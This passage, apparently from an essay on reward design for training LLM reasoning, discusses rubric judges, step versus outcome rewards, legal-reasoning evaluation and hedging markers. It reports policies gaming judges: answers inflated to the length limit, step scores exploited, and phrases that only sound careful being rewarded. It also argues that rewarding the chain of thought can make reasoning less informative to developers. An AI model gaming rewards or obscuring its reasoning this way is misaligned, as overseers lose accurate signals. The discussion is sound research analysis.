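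The effect of a rubric also depends on the judge that applies it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained the same small policy with the same medical rubrics and five different judges. The policies' scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, up from 0.257 before training. When gpt-oss-120b was the judge, 97% of the answers reached the 4,000-character limit, up from 4%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, an explicit length penalty cut the average answer by about half without lowering its score.

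The researchers then used two judges and discarded the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, giving each the average reward of the others in its group so that its advantage was zero. This raised the score from 0.307 for a plain average of the two judges to 0.347. The best version used a different pair of judges, gave more weight to the more confident one, and reached 0.364. GPT-4o-mini was one of the judges in that pair and also graded the benchmark, which may have raised the score. Discarding disagreements can protect against a marker that only one judge rewards, but not against one that both reward.

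### Whether to reward the chain of thought

Every design that scores written reasoning puts some pressure on the chain of thought. The argument against rewarding it is that this pressure can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing what the model does, so developers would learn less from reading the reasoning.

Step rewards can catch some right answers reached by wrong steps. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a policy trained with only an outcome reward can learn to guess the answer and invent the steps. Step scores also give denser feedback, since they distinguish a solution with nine good steps and one bad one from a solution with no good steps.

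These advantages depend on how developers use the scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey the comparisons and find that step scores often work better than whole-solution scores for choosing among finished solutions. The advantage is less clear during reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better. Policies may also exploit step scores severely during training, perhaps because the step labels are too few and too noisy. Labelling steps is also expensive.

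This evidence favours using step scores to select or audit finished solutions, and making the outcome the main reward in training. The gated reward, a compromise, improved on an outcome reward in Fan and colleagues' experiments. But they measured whether the code worked, not whether the reasoning still reflected how the policy arrived at the code, so their result doesn't rebut the argument against rewarding the chain of thought.

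### Fields without checkable answers

Outside mathematics and code, there may be no outcome to use as a gate. Court cases seem to offer one, since a court eventually rules. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court would find a violation. Three senior law students then compared its assessments with the court's.

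The court's method has four steps: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 included almost all of these steps even without instructions, but its analysis was often shallow. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that checking large numbers of photocopies would overburden prison staff. The model missed this point and scored 2 out of 5 on the last step. A grader that checked only whether the four steps were present would have given its answer nearly full marks.

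Three LLM judges agreed with the students 96% to 98% of the time about whether a step was present, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all steps were present. The judges' thoroughness scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did, so agreement among judges was not evidence that they were right.

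The students' ratings were also almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct, with a correlation of 0.08 across 60 assessments. Assessments with correct predictions averaged 4.27 out of 5 for thoroughness, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20.

One reply is that good legal reasoning differs from predicting a court's decision. Raina and colleagues agree, and treat sound reasoning as more important than a correct prediction. A court may have information the model lacks. In the prison case, both sides accepted that the interference had a legal basis, but the model did not receive their submissions. A lawyer with the same limited facts could reason well and still reach a different conclusion from the court's.

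The correlation is also poorly measured. The 60 assessments cover only 22 cases, and most ratings were close to the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even if all 60 were independent, the result would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, and the model's predictions were right 77% to 82% of the time, so a correct prediction mostly means the usual outcome occurred. The study shows that neither score can substitute for the other, but it gives no reason to think that legal reasoning is irrelevant to rulings.

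This makes the court's ruling a poor gate for reasoning rewards. A policy that always predicted a violation would pass the gate in 77% of these cases and could earn credit for a fluent assessment. Specific criteria written by experts look more promising. Raina and colleagues cite a study of Greek bar exams in which LLM judges matched experts only when a rubric pointed to particular passages in expert-annotated answers. In another study, splitting answers into single legal points improved agreement with experts. Both approaches focus on what the answer establishes, but the first needs expert work on every question.

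### Markers that help readers

An evaluator that ignored every marker would also be wrong. "Perhaps" can signal that the evidence is thin, and "wait, the previous line is wrong" can stop a reader from relying on a mistake. "The trigger, not the cause" identifies the claim that the following argument has to prove. Removing such phrases from a sound answer could make it harder to use without changing its logic.

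Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people instead of aiming for no preference for features such as lists. By that standard, a reward model gets worse if it stops giving lists higher scores while readers still find them useful. Human preference is also an imperfect standard, because raters may reward phrases that only sound careful.

It would be better to grade markers by how they help the reader. Researchers could give people the same solution with and without its self-checks and count how many mistakes readers find, or vary the hedges and ask how likely each claim is to be true. "Perhaps" deserves credit if it makes readers' estimates more accurate, but "let me verify this" deserves none if it only makes them trust a wrong answer. An evaluator could then score clarity separately from reasoning and cap the clarity score at a low value, so that helpful signposting could not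 make up for a missing argument.
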